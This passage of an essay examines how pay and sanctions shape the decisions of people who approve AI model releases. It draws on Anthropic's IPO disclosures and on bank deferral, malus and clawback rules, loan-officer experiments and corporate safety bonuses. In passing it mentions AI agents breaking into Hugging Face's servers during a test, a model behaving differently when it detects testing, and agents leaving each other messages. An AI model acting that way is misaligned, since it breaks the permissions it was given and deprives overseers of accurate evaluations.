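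Scapegoating is harder to measure. According to evidence at Sullivan's trial, Uber's chief executive had known about the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors did not charge him. At TSB only the technology chief paid a personal fine. These cases suggest that specialists with a documented task are held liable more easily than the people who set the budget and the deadline, though they don't prove that the wrong person was punished, since both men had failed in duties of their own. A statement of responsibilities for the chief executive, covering the timetable and the staffing of safety work, would make it harder to punish only the specialist. It would also give some protection against the moral crumple zone, because the regime's main duty would not apply to an on-call engineer, who has no such statement.

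### What "reasonable steps" would mean at an AI developer

The British regulator could fine Abarca because the bank had broken an existing rule on outsourcing. Banks, auditors and courts had spent decades working out what supervising a supplier involves. AI developers have few comparable rules. Under the state laws, the main standard is often the company's own framework, so an executive can lower her own legal risk by promising less in it.

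In September 2026 senators were discussing a broader standard, a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters could not establish what would qualify as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a report that draft versions would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, which also leaves open what would qualify as reasonable.

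Much of the difficulty is in setting thresholds. No profession has agreed, for example, how often a model must refuse forbidden cyber requests before an approver may reasonably release it. Expert witnesses would disagree, and many would have worked for the company or one of its competitors. A test that was thorough in January may also be inadequate by June, whereas a bank's duty to check its suppliers changes slowly.

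An AI regime would also start without the institutions that the British one relies on. No American regulator approves the appointment of an AI developer's head of safety, or holds a document that separates her responsibilities from the research director's. No professional body could bar her from practising. The European code's division of roles could serve as a first draft of that document if companies had to name the person in each role and send the names to a regulator.

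People can agree more easily on how an approver should make a decision than on how much risk she may accept. Most would expect her to read the test results, find out which tests are missing, answer objections and check a supplier's assurances. For example, before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, it would have been reasonable to ask the staff who handled the June alert what they had seen.

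## What approvers now stand to gain or lose

The fine that Carlos Abarca paid after the TSB failure, roughly $100,000, is tiny compared with the value of the shares that senior people at AI developers own. Outsiders could value some of those holdings for the first time in autumn 2026, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had to publish what its top executives earn and own.

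### Pay at Anthropic

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day on the Nasdaq, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports.

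Two of the seven matter most for approvals. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision under Anthropic's rewritten policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks from other developers' systems.

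Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held about 245 million shares at the end of September, and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, held about 242 million. These figures, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, include some stock options. At $83 a share, each man's holding was worth about $20 billion, and each gained about $3.4 billion on the first day of trading.

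Their yearly pay matters little by comparison. Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, about three-quarters of it in shares and options, and his salary rose to $1.38 million in July 2026. If the share price rises by one cent, he gains about $2.5 million. If Anthropic offered him a fraction of his salary as a bonus for safe conduct, it would be negligible next to such gains.

Anthropic executives' recent share awards depend on their staying at the company and on the flotation taking effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Anthropic says it wants to keep its leaders and align their interests with long-term shareholder value. Press accounts of the prospectus describe no award that depends on safety. Nasdaq requires listed companies to recover some executive pay after they correct their accounts, but an unsafe release would not trigger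 that rule.

Executives who joined later can also have a lot at stake. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, each letting him buy a share for $1.30. At the flotation price, those he still held at the end of 2025 would be worth about $1.1 billion. Rao doesn't approve releases, but Sharma suggests that before each launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to model the effects of a 90-day delay, including the effect on pay. If Anthropic's board did this, Rao would be estimating a loss that he would share.

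His contract also gives him a year's salary and some of his shares early if Anthropic dismisses him without cause, Financial Express reports. A head of safety with the same terms would risk less of her own money by blocking a release, provided that the contract did not count her refusal as "cause".

Ordinary staff own shares too, and the IPO made thousands of them millionaires. Before that, they had few chances to sell. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that a 2025 buyback let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, for at most $2 million each. Anthropic may now require staff to sell through plans that fix the timing in advance, according to AskFuzz's *anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post ipo*, which relays Reuters' reporting. Such a plan would stop an evaluator from selling quickly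 after seeing alarming test results, but she would still want a high share price on the dates when her plan sells.

### Pay at other developers

US rules require listed companies to publish the pay of their chief executive, their finance chief and three other highly paid executives. These disclosures need not include the head of an AI laboratory inside a large company, and they almost never cover the people who test models.

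Sundar Pichai's reported pay for 2025 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, was $10.9 million, including $8.8 million for his personal security. By a measure that includes changes in the value of shares he has yet to receive, the figure was $213.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. Pichai probably loses a smaller fraction of his wealth than Amodei does when a model is late, because Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and other businesses. The same is probably true of Mark Zuckerberg, who has long taken a $1 salary at Meta and whose fortune is mostly in its shares.

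Microsoft comes closest to a stated link between pay and safety. In 2024 it said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity. That gives them a reason to protect Microsoft's products and customers, but cybersecurity is only loosely related to the decision to release a model.

OpenAI had not listed its shares by late November 2026, so it did not have to publish an executive pay table like Anthropic's. Its staff receive much of their pay in equity. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although he has held stakes in firms that do business with it.

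### A simple model of the approver's choice

Suppose an approver must decide whether to release a model now or delay it, and cares only about money. She owns shares worth *e*. A delay would reduce the company's value by a share *G*, so she keeps *e* × *G* by going ahead. But if she goes ahead, there is a chance *p* of a serious incident, which would reduce the company's value by a share *D*. After an incident she also has a chance *q* of a personal sanction that costs her *s*. She does better by going ahead when:

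*e* × *G* > *p* × (*e* × *D* + *q* × *s*)

In an invented example, an approver owns $10 million in company shares. A delay would lower the company's value by 2%, while going ahead carries a 1% chance of an incident that would lower it by 30%. Going ahead saves her $200,000, against an expected loss of $30,000 (a 1% chance of losing $3 million).

A sanction would have to add the other $170,000 to her expected loss. Even if it were certain to follow an incident, it would need to be $17 million, and she would have only $7 million left after the incident. A fine the size of Abarca's would add $1,000. The gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the holding, so with these numbers the sanction always has to be 1.7 times the holding, which for Kaplan would be about $34 billion.

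The harshest financial sanction would take all the approver's remaining shares. The table shows how likely an incident would have to be for that threat to make her withhold approval.

| Chance that she loses her remaining shares after an incident | Chance of an incident at which she holds back |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| Certain | 2% |

Even if an approver is certain to be sanctioned after an incident, she goes ahead when the chance of an incident is below 2%, the same figure as the cost of delay. In practice the sanction is far from certain, because it is hard to prove how much one approver added to the risk. If an incident would bring only a one-in-ten chance of losing everything to a sanction, she would still go ahead at a 5% risk of an incident that wipes out nearly a third of the company's value.

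The cost of delay is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news of slower growth in the third quarter, so 2% for a delayed model is at least plausible. Anthropic also had $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and many of those payments would presumably still come due during a delay. But it had about $131 billion on hand before the flotation raised another $79 billion, so a delay of a few months shouldn't threaten its survival.

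Another assumption in the model is that a delay removes the risk entirely. If two more weeks of testing would only halve the chance of an incident, going ahead adds just $15,000 to her expected loss. Selling half her shares before the incident has the same effect. Such sales are easier now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, and they are one reason to defer pay.

Another assumption, that every dollar is equally valuable to her, makes the model too pessimistic. Someone with $10 million would hardly notice an extra $200,000 but would suffer badly if she lost everything. Suppose instead that each halving of her wealth hurts her equally, and that the shares are all she has. At a 1% risk of an incident, she would hold back if the incident were certain to cost her about 87% of her wealth. The fall in the share price would take $3 million, so the sanction would have to be about $5.7 million,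 which she could pay. But if an incident had only a one in ten chance of leading to a sanction, the sanction would have to take practically everything she had left.

Even a well-designed sanction would not account for most of the harm from a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only their shares, however much damage the company does to others. Anthropic warned investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An approver who thought only about the company's value would ignore any damage beyond what the company could pay.

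### What the model leaves out

Altman is a useful test of the model because, if he still owns no equity, under the model he would hold back whenever he faced the slightest risk of a sanction. OpenAI's frequent releases suggest that he has other motives. A chief executive may want to win or be remembered for building something important, and may sincerely believe that the AI system will do more good than harm.

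Conscience can deter an approver much more than a fine. In the example, an approver who would give up $17 million to avoid having caused the incident has enough reason to hold back. She can also feel guilty even if no investigator identifies her, so *q* could be close to 1. Conscience is a weaker deterrent when many people contributed, because each can tell herself that someone else was responsible.

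Some people are willing to give up large sums for their principles. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

Amodei similarly claims that safety decisions have cost Anthropic a lot of money, and he lists examples in a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

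Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The company then delayed its next model on its own, which is better evidence than the promise. Someone reasoning only from Amodei's $20 billion would not have predicted the delay.

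One explanation is that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. A 2% fall would cost Amodei about $400 million without changing how he lives. He and the other founders have also pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. The pledge reduces what he gains from a release, but it could make a release easier to justify, since most of the money lost by waiting would have gone to charity.

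Approvers may also have moral reasons not to delay. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do far more to raise safety standards across the industry if its own models are among the best. An approver who believes this may feel that she would make the world more dangerous by letting a competitor get ahead. She could be right, but if she owns shares in the company, she also has a financial motive to believe it.

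Reputation and promotion affect people differently depending on their position. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists damage to Amodei's reputation as a business risk, so a scandal would hurt both his name and the value of his shares. But investors can't easily remove him for missing a revenue target, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and the trust can elect most of the board. An evaluator has no such protection. If she delays a launch and the model later proves harmless, her colleagues may remember only the delay, and her manager may promote someone else.

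Finally, an approver who believes that a model could cause a catastrophe may fear for her own life and her family's, and no regulator could threaten her with anything worse. That fear gives her much less reason to prevent smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into another company's servers, which are unlikely to hurt her or anyone she knows.

### Should evaluators get cash instead of shares?

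The people who assess a model's risks usually receive shares too, so they can lose money by reporting a serious danger. A simple remedy is to pay them entirely in cash, which would keep their pay the same whether their reports stopped a release or cleared it.

The greater danger is that an approver would come to believe the convenient answer, rather than knowingly lie. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's private judgements shifted towards the side they were working for, even when they were paid to be accurate. The participants were not AI evaluators, but the same bias could easily affect someone deciding whether an ambiguous test result is worrying.

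The main argument for letting evaluators hold shares is that shares make their warnings more believable. If an evaluator would lose $200,000 by convincing her colleagues that a model is too dangerous to release, they have good reason to think she means it. Shares may also make her feel like an ordinary member of the company, and colleagues could listen to her more readily than to a specially paid inspector they see as part of a rival safety camp.

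Supporters of cash reply that if a company needs to know how loyal an evaluator is, or what her warning cost her, before it acts on her evidence, its process for managing risk is already broken. That is true, but some companies' processes probably are broken, and evaluators have to work in them. Cash still seems the better choice, because shares add credibility only when she gives a warning, but can influence her judgement every time, including when she decides that there is nothing to report.

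Cost is a weaker objection to paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Suppose a developer employs a thousand technical staff on $900,000 a year each, two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing all those shares with cash would cost $600 million a year. Doing so only for 30 staff who evaluate risks would cost $18 million a year.

The company would have to decide who those 30 are, which is hard because a researcher might spend three months testing a model and then return to building the next one, still holding shares from her earlier work. Good researchers might also refuse to move into evaluation if it meant giving up future shares in a fast-growing company. But a company needs to know who is responsible for its risk assessments anyway, and it could make up for some of the lost shares with a higher cash salary.

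More ambitious schemes also have problems. A company could pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then award a huge prize, but only people with other income could afford the job, and that income might come from someone with an interest in their conclusions. It could stop giving shares to any technical staff, which would also remove the bias from the people around the evaluators but would cost far more. It could also create shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, though someone would have to decide when that had happened.

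Anthropic already uses the cash approach for some of its overseers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested", and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed fee. From 2027, outside directors will get $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares each year. One of those directors, Vas Narasimhan, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay and sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He is well placed to propose linking executive pay to safety. His own conflict of interest would be small at first, since a delay that cut the company's value by 2% would reduce one year's share award by $6,500.

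Cash pay is much harder to use with the approvers because of the shares they already own. If Anthropic paid Amodei and Kaplan entirely in cash from now on, each would still hold about $20 billion in shares.

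## Deferred pay, clawback and safety bonuses

A company may not be able to change how many shares its approvers already own, but it can decide when they receive their next award and what would make them lose it. Bank regulators have set rules on both since the 2008 financial crisis. Industrial companies have experimented with safety bonuses for longer.

Deferral means paying part of a reward years after the work is done. Malus cuts deferred pay before the company pays it out, and clawback recovers pay afterwards. A safety bonus rewards people for hitting a target on a measure of safety, such as the injury rate.

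| Arrangement | What usually triggers a loss | Who decides | How staff or their employer can offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Nothing, unless the award is in shares and their price falls | The board's pay committee; in banking, a regulator sets the minimum | A larger award or a higher salary makes up for the wait |
| Malus | Misconduct, poor risk management or heavy losses that emerge before payment | The pay committee | More pay in forms that malus cannot touch, such as salary |
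| Clawback | Similar events that emerge after payment; at American listed companies, a correction to the accounts | The pay committee, and a court if the employee refuses | A bonus that grows faster than the company's returns |
| Safety bonus | A missed target | Whoever chooses the measure and scores it | Easy targets, or accidents that nobody reports |

Cutting an award before it is paid (malus) is much easier than recovering it afterwards (clawback), when the employee may have spent the money or paid tax on it and the company may have to sue to get it back. Deferring pay is little threat by itself, but it means the company still holds money that it can withhold later.

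An employer that wants its staff to take risks can often restore the incentive that a rule removes. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) describes a theoretical result by Thanassoulis and Tanaka that a bank subject to clawback can do this by offering a bonus that rises more than proportionally with shareholders' returns. Stock options work this way. An option to buy a share at $83 pays nothing on its final day whether the share is then worth $80 or $8, so its owner loses no more if the price ends far below $83 than if it ends just below.

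### When deferral reduces risk

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) argues that keeping people's pay at risk for longer may not make them more careful, because shareholders set the other terms of the contract. In the paper's model, a bank's shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank if its bets fail. A deferral rule doesn't change that motive, and shareholders can respond by changing salaries or the size of bonuses.

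The rule makes it more expensive to motivate the banker, much as a tax would. Its effect on risk depends on whether it adds more to the cost of motivating risky behaviour or prudence. In the model, a moderate delay reliably reduces risk only when the banker has lucrative offers elsewhere. Roughly, the bank then has to raise her deferred pay to keep her, which gives her more to lose if the bank fails. For a banker without such offers, the effect depends on how quickly failures reveal bad decisions. A compulsory delay far longer than the bank would have chosen always increases risk.

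Senior people at AI developers usually have lucrative offers, so moderately delaying their pay looks promising. The developers' shareholders also want more risk than is good for society, because outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. But Hoffmann and colleagues prefer to deal with this motive directly, by making a bank's shareholders put more of their own money behind its risks. For AI, the closest equivalent might be to require developers to hold reserves or insurance against harm to others, with deferred pay as a supplement.

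### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose the evaluation lead at the imaginary company divides her week between running scheduled tests, which the company can count, and following up odd results, which it can't. If the company pays her a bonus for each completed test, she will finish more tests and investigate fewer odd results, even though an odd result might be the only sign of a serious danger.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In a simple version, a worker spends *t*₁ hours on the measured task and *t*₂ on the unmeasured one. An hour earns her *b*₁ or *b*₂, and the strain of work, *C*, depends only on her total hours. She chooses her hours to maximise:

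*b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An hour of either task is equally tiring, so she spends all her time on whichever pays more. The company can't measure the second task, so it can't pay a bonus for it (*b*₂ is zero), and if it pays any bonus for the first, she does none of the second. If she would do a reasonable amount of work out of interest or professional pride, a flat salary gets better results than a bonus. The company could also split the job, giving the measurable work to one person and the unmeasurable work to someone on a flat salary.

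People care about more than bonuses, so the switch is rarely this complete. The model still points to a risk for an approver, because it is far easier to see whether she met a launch date than how hard she looked for reasons to postpone it.

### People paid to approve loans

Like the people who approve AI releases and training runs, loan officers decide on incomplete evidence, and the results of a bad approval appear later. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited 206 loan officers from banks in India and had them make 14,369 decisions on real small-business applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The officers saw only the information the lender had at the time of the application.

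Each session had six applications. Four were for loans that borrowers had repaid, one was for a loan that had defaulted, and the lender had rejected the sixth. The experimenters randomly assigned each officer to a pay scheme for the session. Amounts are in rupees; the typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at the time. The last three columns follow from each scheme's rules, counting the rejected application as a bad loan.

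| Scheme | Pay for approving a good loan / approving a bad loan / refusing | Approve all six | Refuse all six | Judge all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 20 / 0 / 10 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Strong incentive | 50 / −100 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume bonus | 20 / 20 / 0 | 120 | 0 | 80 |

Compared with the weak incentive, the strong one made officers about 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that later defaulted. They approved only slightly fewer loans overall, and the lender's profit per approved loan would have been $149 to $176 higher, about 3% of a typical loan. The volume bonus raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, from 71%. Officers on this bonus also gave applications better risk ratings, although the ratings did not affect their pay. This fits the worry that approvers come to believe the convenient answer, but the officers may also have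 wanted their ratings to match their decisions.

In some sessions, Cole and colleagues charged loan officers a small fee to open extra sections of an application, so reviewing it more carefully cost them money. Compared with the weak incentive, officers under the strong incentive bought about 1.2 more sections when paid immediately, but about half a section fewer when paid 90 days later. In the paper's summary, the loss of effort is more modest, at 5% to 14%. Delay also weakened the effect of the volume bonus, and loans approved under a delayed volume bonus were more profitable than those approved under an immediate one.

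Deferral therefore seems to weaken the incentive to do whatever the pay rewards. That would help at an AI developer whose awards mainly encourage releases, but could do harm at one that had found a way to reward careful judgement. The experiment involved only a few dollars, though, and someone waiting for several million would probably take the deferred part more seriously.

Cole and colleagues also tried a rough form of clawback. They gave officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which the officers could lose by making bad decisions. The officers seemed to look at more of each file, but the difference was not statistically significant.

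*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied pay by volume at a large American bank. In January 2005, the bank cut the salaries of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England to 80% of the old level and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The data covered more than 130 officers and 30,000 applications over two years.

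The bank made 31% more new loans under the scheme, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. Assignment to the scheme depended on which of two old personnel systems an officer belonged to, so it wasn't random, but the two groups' loans had looked similar the year before.

As a safeguard, officers at the bank lost the bonus if reviewers found that more than 5% of their approvals were badly underwritten. Defaults still rose, even though the approved loans looked no worse on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked "soft" information, meaning doubts they might have formed in an interview that credit scores didn't capture. The bank's statistical model for predicting defaults also stopped working well for these officers' loans, partly because many were larger than the loans used to fit it.

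Someone who approves AI releases and earns a bonus for fast ones could make the same mistake. A model might pass every numerical threshold in the safety framework while an evaluator suspects, without being able to say why, that it behaves differently when it detects a test. A reviewer who later checks the paperwork will see only that the model passed the thresholds. Competition could make this worse. In Heider and Inderst's (2012) economic model, banks facing more competition lower their lending standards and may ignore soft information altogether, turning their loan officers into salespeople.

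### Laboratory tests of malus and caps

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Bank of England researchers and a colleague in which volunteers chose investments for an imaginary bank. One group received a bonus proportional to the return. A second received the same bonus up to a cap. A third faced malus, which meant losing the bonus if the project failed in the following period.

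People with the plain proportional bonus took more risk than they had when investing imaginary money of their own. The cap and malus both reduced risk-taking, but the cap also discouraged effort. In a separate task, participants could find better investments by doing tedious arithmetic. Nearly 20% of those with a cap did none, compared with 9% of those with the plain bonus and 7% of those facing malus.

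The benefits faded when the experimenters paid a bonus only to people who hit a high target. All three groups then chose riskier investments, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. An approver whose shares vest only after the company goes public, or once revenue reaches a certain level, faces that kind of target. Adding malus to her contract may do little to reduce her risk-taking while the target remains.

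A follow-up experiment by Harris, Tanaka and Soane with 253 participants found that paying people for beating their peers also weakened the effects of caps and malus. Participants took less risk when their bonus depended on their whole team avoiding a loss. An AI developer could try this by putting part of the research director's and the safety director's pay at risk together. This would give the research director a reason to listen to bad news, but it would also give both directors a reason to keep quiet about it afterwards.

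### What bank pay rules have changed

Actual pay rules have had less clear effects than the laboratory versions. From 2010, Britain required banks to defer part of senior bankers' bonuses for at least three years. According to *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Kleymenova and Tuna found that British banks then contributed less risk to the financial system when compared with other British companies, but not when compared with European or American banks. Regulators everywhere were tightening other rules at the time, so the effect of deferral is hard to isolate.

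Employers' attempts to compensate staff for longer deferral are easier to see. In 2016, British regulators raised the minimum deferral period to five or seven years for some senior bankers and left it at three for others. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) followed pay at six large British banks and found that the affected bankers' total pay rose faster than their colleagues'. The banks had also been deferring more of these bankers' bonuses than the rules required, and they reduced that excess. The affected bankers were more senior, which could explain part of the difference.

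A cap on bonuses had a similar side effect. From 2014, European rules limited a banker's bonus to the amount of her fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. When British bankers got close to the upper limit, their fixed pay grew faster and their total pay did not noticeably fall. Increasing fixed pay is a poor way to make people careful, because malus and clawback usually don't apply to it.

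Britain scrapped its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023. De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with European ones that still had the cap and found no immediate rise in the risk of extreme losses. However, the British banks' shares became more sensitive to market-wide swings, and the banks borrowed more. Their top managers' pay rose by almost 19% relative to that of their European peers, entirely because of higher bonuses. Two years may be too short to tell whether the risk of a collapse has changed.

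In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority shortened the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered, down from seven for the most senior managers. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) supports that choice with evidence that, in recent years, about 70% of bad outcomes from risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three.

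The new rules keep only part of a bonus at risk for all of those four years. Banks must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, so they must defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. The rules also let banks pay senior managers the deferred part in stages from the first year. If the bank pays it in four equal parts, only £117,000 is still unpaid during the fourth year. If a manager's mistake comes to light then, the manager has already received three-quarters of the deferred money, and the bank would have to claw it back.

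Two other provisions partly make up for this. Regulators expect a bank to stop paying out all deferred awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. A bank may also cut an award from a year other than the one in which the misconduct occurred. Otherwise, an employee could escape a penalty because her mistake happened in a year when she had no bonus.

### A safe year with eleven deaths

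On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people and started the largest marine oil spill in history. Nine of the dead worked for Transocean, which owned the rig and operated it for BP. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

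Transocean's executives still received part of their safety bonus for 2010. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for their annual cash bonuses, and the company measured it mainly by the rate of recordable injuries and an estimate of how severe its incidents could have been. Transocean told shareholders that, by these statistics, 2010 was the best year for safety in its history. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

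An injury rate can improve in a year with a disaster because it counts cases regardless of severity. The usual American rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. At a company with 20,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, 160 injuries give a rate of 0.80. If the company has 20 fewer sprains and cuts the next year but an explosion kills eleven workers, the rate falls to about 0.76.

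Preventing explosions requires different work from preventing sprains. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker criticised the company for treating a falling injury rate as evidence that its dangerous processes were under control.

An AI developer could easily choose a similar measure, such as the proportion of forbidden requests that a model refuses or the number of policy breaches per million conversations. Both are worth tracking, but neither figure would have changed much in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, because no customer was involved.

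Transocean's board could also ignore its own formula. It had paid executives no bonuses for 2009, after four workers died. Somebody has to be willing to override a bonus formula after a terrible year, though the formula is useful in ordinary ones.

### Bonuses that discourage reports

People can also meet an injury target by not reporting injuries. Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed workers who packed goods at three American factories. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had symptoms they linked to their work, and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Pransky and colleagues thought the companies' safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting.

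Punishing workers who get hurt may discourage injury reports more than the threat of losing a safety prize does. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb and colleagues, 2013) surveyed about a thousand apprentice carpenters and found that reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined injured workers. It found little evidence that reward schemes alone reduced reporting. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012 and found only two studies that had tested whether incentive schemes reduce reporting. Neither found a link, although experts told the office that schemes based on injury rates probably do discourage reports.

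The evidence against modest safety prizes is therefore weaker than their critics often claim. But a large bonus for having few incidents would be dangerous at an AI developer, where the most valuable reports are of near misses that nobody outside would otherwise discover. An engineer who finds agents leaving each other messages could cost her whole department its bonus by mentioning it. A company that wants to tie bonuses to safety could instead reward staff for investigating reports quickly. They could game that too, by closing investigations early, but the bonus would give them no reason to hide the first sign of trouble.

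### Boeing and Microsoft

Boeing gave safety more weight in its bonuses after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of the annual bonus in its airliner division. The company reduced this to 40% and based the other 60% on safety and quality. Staff also had to complete training in both to qualify.

Boeing's production later became steadier, and in October 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration let it build more of these aircraft each month. This is weak evidence about the effect of bonuses, because the regulator had also capped production, sent more inspectors into the factories and demanded an improvement plan, and Boeing had replaced its chief executive. Safety and quality had already counted for a small part of the bonus before the panel blew out, which was evidently not enough.

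Microsoft linked its senior leaders' pay to security in May 2024, after a breach the previous year in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. A government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and the company's inadequate security culture. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of the leaders' bonuses.

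The first visible effect was on Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He asked the board to take his responsibility for security into account, and it cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. The cut equalled about 7% of his total pay, which still rose by 63% to $79.1 million because most of it was in shares.

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first fix hadn't fully closed. One breach, or one year without any, is too little evidence to judge whether the security bonuses worked. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review and assigned thousands of engineers to it, which probably changed more than the bonuses did.

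### Wells Fargo takes back pay

The Wells Fargo case shows that a board can recover large sums from senior executives. Branch staff had demanding targets for selling extra accounts and cards, and they met them by opening as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have wanted. The bank could count the accounts but made little effort to check whether customers had agreed to them.

Regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016. Later that month the board applied malus, cancelling $41 million in unpaid share awards to the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $19 million in awards to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. In April 2017, after its own investigation, the board clawed back $28 million it had already paid Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options.

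The penalties came late. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure on branch staff in December 2013, and the board's investigators traced some of the misconduct to 2002 or earlier. Wells Fargo had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years before it reduced its leaders' pay. The possibility of losing pay evidently hadn't worried those leaders enough, perhaps because they didn't believe the board would act. The scandal might have deterred executives at other banks more than the written policy had deterred those at Wells Fargo.

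### Pay for someone who approves a release

Suppose the imaginary company wants to put part of Helen Marsh's pay at risk. A four-year deferral looks long in an industry where a model may be obsolete within a year. If customers misuse a model through an API, the company will often find out within months. The first signs of the Hugging Face incident went unrecognised for about two months.

Other harms could take much longer. Criminals may find new uses for published weights years after the release, and a model that subtly altered safety research could leave errors that nobody notices until someone relies on the results. British regulators could choose four years because they had records of how long bankers' bad decisions had taken to surface. AI developers could collect the same information about their own incidents. Until they have it, it would be sensible to pay the whole deferred award at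 the end of the period instead of in yearly instalments, so that all of it can still be withheld when the slower harms appear.

The approver might also escape the penalty by leaving. A competitor that wants to hire her can offer shares to replace any award she would forfeit. British banking rules deal with this by letting the old bank seek a cut in the replacement award. AI developers have no such arrangement, and one company could not create it alone.

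Deferral would cover only a small part of what senior approvers stand to gain. If Marsh deferred $1 million a year for four years, she would have up to $4 million at risk, well below the $17 million sanction in the earlier payoff example. Deferring pay would make little difference to a founder with $20 billion, so the company would have to restrict sales of existing shares. A two-year ban on sales after each release would stop an approver from selling shares before problems emerge, but she would still gain if the release succeeded.

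An approver might try to protect her pay by refusing everything. In the Indian experiment, the strong incentive made this unprofitable, because refusing all six applications earned nothing and good judgement earned 200 rupees. But that design depends on harm being fairly common. An officer who gains 50 rupees from a good loan and loses 100 on a bad one does best to approve whenever the chance of a bad loan is below one in three. Applied to model releases, the same payoffs would reward approval at just under a one-in-three chance of disaster, a risk no one should accept.

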